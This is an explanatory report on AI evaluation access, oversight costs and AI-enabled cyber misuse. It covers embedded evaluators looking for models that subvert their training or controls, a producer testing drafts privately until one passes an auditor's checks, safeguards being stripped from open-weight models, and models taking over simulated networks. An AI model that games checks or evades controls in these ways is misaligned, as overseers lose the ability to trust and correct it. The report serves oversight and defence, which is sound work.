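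By then, AI companies had begun to let evaluators work inside their offices. They had pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR would get "employee-like access". Сизов (2026) describes the terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six METR researchers received company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require redactions in set categories, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

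Access during development matters because testing the finished model is too late for some risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, a breach involving OpenAI's agents, because they arose much earlier. Some risks also depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which nobody can measure by questioning the model.

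OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their own training or controls. The team may explain publicly what limits OpenAI placed on its work. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

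Sam Altman promised employee-level access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that OpenAI had not kept the promise.

Others doubt that even Anthropic's version is a real check. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR had too few staff, close social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. An accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic's own comparison with bank examiners is weakest on authority, because a bank can't ask its examiners to leave. More money would solve METR's staffing problem, but only a law could make its access permanent. Irene Solaiman of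 Hugging Face said that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

### When high costs and cheap checks help

Expensive test-time compute can make oversight easier. If an ability first appears at 100 times an ordinary budget and prices fall tenfold a year, society has two years to prepare, by the lead-time formula. At that rate, the price of something like the Navier–Stokes run would take almost five years to fall from $6.5 million to $100. The delay only helps if the company tells people what it has done, as OpenAI did. It can also be much shorter. GPT-6.2 Sol matched Astra's score cheaply within eleven weeks.

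A high price also reduces the number of people to watch. Few customers can pay for 10,000 agents, and the company selling the computation can see who they are. An AI company that reviewed every account spending more than $100,000 a month would notice a customer the size of OpenClaw. It would miss someone who spent $5,000 on a single dangerous question, and it would not see an open-weight model running on someone else's chips.

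Checking an answer can take far less computing than finding it. Once the Navier–Stokes proof was in Lean, anyone could run the proof checker for a tiny fraction of what OpenAI had spent on finding the proof. A person still has to confirm that the theorem in Lean is the one the company claims to have proved. METR also found that agents could complete days or weeks of work where verifying progress took few resources. In such cases, a university or even a determined amateur can check the work of a company with a thousand times the budget.

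This advantage disappears when no reliable test exists. Suppose a developer uses Astra to write a 300-page report on the effects of a new dam. The report is about 200,000 tokens long and costs $10 to generate. An official who reads 250 words a minute would need ten hours to read it, or $1,200 at $120 an hour, before checking any claims about fish or flooding. Astra could read the report for $2, but it may accept the same plausible mistakes that it makes when writing.

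A rich producer can also search for whatever gets past the checker. If an auditor wrongly approves 5% of faulty reports, and a company privately tests 20 independent faulty drafts against a copy of the auditor's software, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. The company can then show the auditor only a draft that passed. An auditor can make this harder by keeping some tests secret or by asking for the rejected drafts.

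Showing that a model can't do something takes more computing than showing that it can. One working attack is enough to prove that a model can carry it out, but an evaluator needs thousands of attempts to show that a user with 100 would probably fail. When the evidence is inside a company, as was most of what METR found most informative at Anthropic, an outsider can't check the claim no matter how much computing they buy.

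## How spending power changes the risk of misuse

When a capable assistant becomes cheaper, it becomes cheaper for criminals too. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares what two models cost to run on cybersecurity tasks that both could complete every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost 28 cents. A small clinic could check its software for about a forty-fifth of the earlier price, but someone trying to steal the clinic's records would get the same saving.

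### A few rich attackers or many poor ones

Attackers who want money have to earn more than they spend. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, each success costs c/p on average. Suppose a successful break-in at a small shop is worth $500 to a thief, and one attempt in twenty succeeds. At $50 per attempt, each success costs $1,000, so the thief leaves the shop alone. At $5 per attempt, each success costs $100, and the shop is worth attacking even though its defences are no worse than before.

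Lower prices also let more people attack. Suppose 10 of 1,000 would-be attackers can spend $10,000 on an attack and the rest can spend $100. If an attack costs $10,000 today, only those ten can afford it. If prices fall tenfold a year, the same attack will cost $100 in two years, and all 1,000 will be able to afford it.

Rich attackers, such as states and large criminal groups, can buy the strongest results first and keep trying against one valuable target. Whether they are more dangerous than many poorer attackers depends on the kind of harm. Losses from fraud and data theft grow with the number of attackers, so falling prices matter most for those crimes. A single successful attack on a power grid could do enormous damage, so an ability that only ten groups can afford is already a serious risk.

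### How success rises with the token budget

Until late 2025, larger budgets rarely changed the results of cyber tests, because models soon got stuck. AISI and the security company Irregular retested this by running their private tests on models released through November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that the newer models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. Success rates in AISI's tests rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

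Although these budgets were large for a test, a criminal could easily afford them. An attempt under the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated that with 2.5 million tokens, the best models could complete tasks that take a skilled human about 2 hours, with an 80% success rate. With 20 times as many tokens (50 million), that rose to about 14 hours. Among models released over the previous year, the trend toward longer tasks was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so newer models have increased the advantage of being able to spend more.

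Extra computation helps with hacking because an agent can often test whether an attempt has worked. By contrast, every model's performance on HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, levelled off within its usual computing budget.

Taking over a whole network requires many successes in a row. Taking over The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, involves 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. A later simulation, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberate way in. The table combines results from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, its comparison of open-weight models, and its December 2026 report on Zero Energy. The Zero Energy costs come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*.

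| Network | Model | Limit or cost per attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million tokens (about $85) | 16 of 32 steps on average |
| The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 100 million tokens (about $46) | Stalled after step 11 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million tokens | 22 steps on average, finished 3 times in 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | $429 (median) | Solved in all 11 completed runs |
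| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | $168 (median) | Solved in all 12 runs |

On Zero Energy, the right model mattered more than a large budget. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run cost about $50. The median cost fell by 61% between the two Astra models, which came out about eleven weeks apart. Both Astra models meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold. A model meets this threshold if it can find working attacks on many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

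AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests, so an ordinary customer could not expect the same results. The Last Ones is also easier than many real networks, because nobody is defending it and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. Results on real software were more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra found previously unknown flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, and that its successful runs were much cheaper. However, Astra left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved.

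Safeguards on a closed model lose much of their value once an open-weight model can do the same things. In July, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It cautioned that open-weight models might take longer to match more recent jumps in ability, such as Mythos Preview's.

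### What attackers did in 2026

Most of the reported attacks fit the pattern of falling prices. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It said attackers' costs had fallen, largely because they could combine widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The tools made old methods cheaper to use on more targets, but they gave a typical attacker no new ability, and none of the weaknesses exploited was new.

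Three weeks earlier, the NCSC had described a flood of newly discovered software flaws but no matching rise in exploitation so far (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Both statements can be true if attackers were mostly using AI to exploit weaknesses that organisations had left open for years.

There is less public evidence about well-funded attackers. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) says suspected Chinese actors had reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August. Booz Allen is a consultancy with a commercial interest in cyber defence, and it does not present this as established fact. Espionage is less likely to appear in public statistics than a theft of customer data that a company has to report.

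Businesses in Japan reported 830 cases of unauthorised access in the first half of October 2026, compared with 303 in all of September and 1,256 in all of fiscal 2025, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). That is about 52 a day, five times September's rate. The total of 260 million people affected since April counts many people more than once, and the data leave out financial and telecommunications firms.

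How much of this rise came from AI is uncertain. *Double Trouble* (2026), an article on Nippon.com, describes many of the attacks as powered by AI tools. Japan's National Cybersecurity Office called the use of AI only a possibility, according to the trade publication ScanNetSecurity. The number of reports may also overstate the number of attacks, because one attack on a supplier could lead ten of its customers to file separate reports. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes a rise in breaches through suppliers.

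On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted governments, police and other critical services worldwide since at least October. "Super Intelligence" is the term a Trump administration order prescribes for artificial intelligence (Skinner, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, 2026). The FBI did not name the victims or the culprits. It also gave no count of incidents, and people still chose the targets and supervised the attacks, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026). The warning is good evidence that attackers use these tools, but not of how many attacks would have happened without them.

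### Whether defenders can outspend attackers

Defenders have far more money in total than criminals do, but they have to protect every system, while an attacker needs to find only one weak system. Sharing the cost of repairs gives defenders an advantage, because an attacker usually has to spend something on each new target. If a flaw costs $5,000 to fix and a million people use the software, the repair costs half a cent per person.

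Finding security problems now costs much less than fixing them. If a company had permission to run GPT-6.2 Astra against its own network and did so once a month, at $168 per test, it would spend about $2,000 a year. If each test revealed a problem that took an engineer 40 hours to fix at $120 an hour, the repairs would cost $57,600 a year. A large organisation's advantage over a small one therefore comes more from its staff than from its token budget.

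Small organisations can still get useful help from ordinary models. When AISI had several models test its own systems, all of them found problems worth fixing. But one basic commercial alarm system flagged none of the models' activity as a security event. A small firm relying on a similar system might not notice a real attack.

Years of underspending add to the problem. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that after the Zero Energy results, the NCSC told organisations to put fewer systems on the internet and install security updates within hours. A five-person firm can take an unused system offline at little cost, but it may not be able to pay someone to install updates at night.

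### What early access for defenders achieved

Early access to Claude Mythos Preview gave the members of Project Glasswing a head start. In the programme's first weeks, Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic then extended the programme to about 150 more organisations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

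Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. That was more than ten times as many as a comparable scan with an older Claude model found, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and flagged 6,202 serious flaws. Independent security firms checked a large subset and confirmed 90.6% of the flaws they checked, so most of the 6,202 were probably real.

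Repairs came much more slowly. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month* listed 1,726 confirmed flaws in open-source software after the first month, but only 97 patches. After five months, Anthropic reported 421 fixes in its public ledger, or about 84 a month. At that rate, repairing the first 1,726 flaws would take about 20 months, roughly three to five times as long as open-weight models have recently taken to catch up. Many open-source projects depend on volunteers, who don't gain more time for repairs when more flaws are found.

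Outsiders have had trouble checking the results. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, found that the ledger's lists didn't match one another or add up to 421, though it still considers AI very useful for finding flaws. The security expert Bruce Schneier was harsher in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, criticising Anthropic for withholding details and denying that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The evidence is strongest for organisations like Mozilla, which had engineers ready to make the repairs.

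### Which spending leaves a trace

A company that sells access to a model can check customers' identities, see what they ask and close their accounts. It can also restrict some customers more than others, as OpenAI did when it trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it had flagged as potentially high risk. Developers lose these options when they publish a model's weights, because anyone can then copy the model, remove its safeguards and run it in private. AISI found that the safeguards of recent open-weight models barely impeded its tests.

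An AI company can identify large operations from spending records more easily than dangerous ones. If it looked only for very large bills, it would miss a customer who spent $168 on a single run of GPT-6.2 Astra, about as much as an average developer spends on Codex in a month. The company therefore has to judge the requests, and a thief's requests can look much like an honest security tester's. Trusted access, which opens restricted functions only to vetted users, helps separate the two, but a small firm may lack the time or credentials to apply.

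Illegal resellers weaken identity checks, because the AI company sees the reseller's account and not the person behind each request. People who run open-weight models on rented chips may leave a billing record, but the charge can be too small to attract attention. At the developer's advertised price, a 100-million-token run with DeepSeek V4-Pro costs $1.19.

Withdrawing free software after its release does little to stop people using it. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, stopped hosting the open-source testing tool ARTEX on 8 October, after attackers began using it. ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet by late November, 90% of them first seen after the removal. Some of the panels belonged to researchers and legitimate testers.

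A state with its own data centre leaves no customer record. Spending records are therefore most useful against attackers who need a lot of computation but have to buy it from someone else.

Raising prices for everyone would be a poor safeguard against misuse. If an attack costs $100 and brings in $500, a thief would still make $300 if the cost doubled, while a student might have to give up a subscription that went from $20 to $40.
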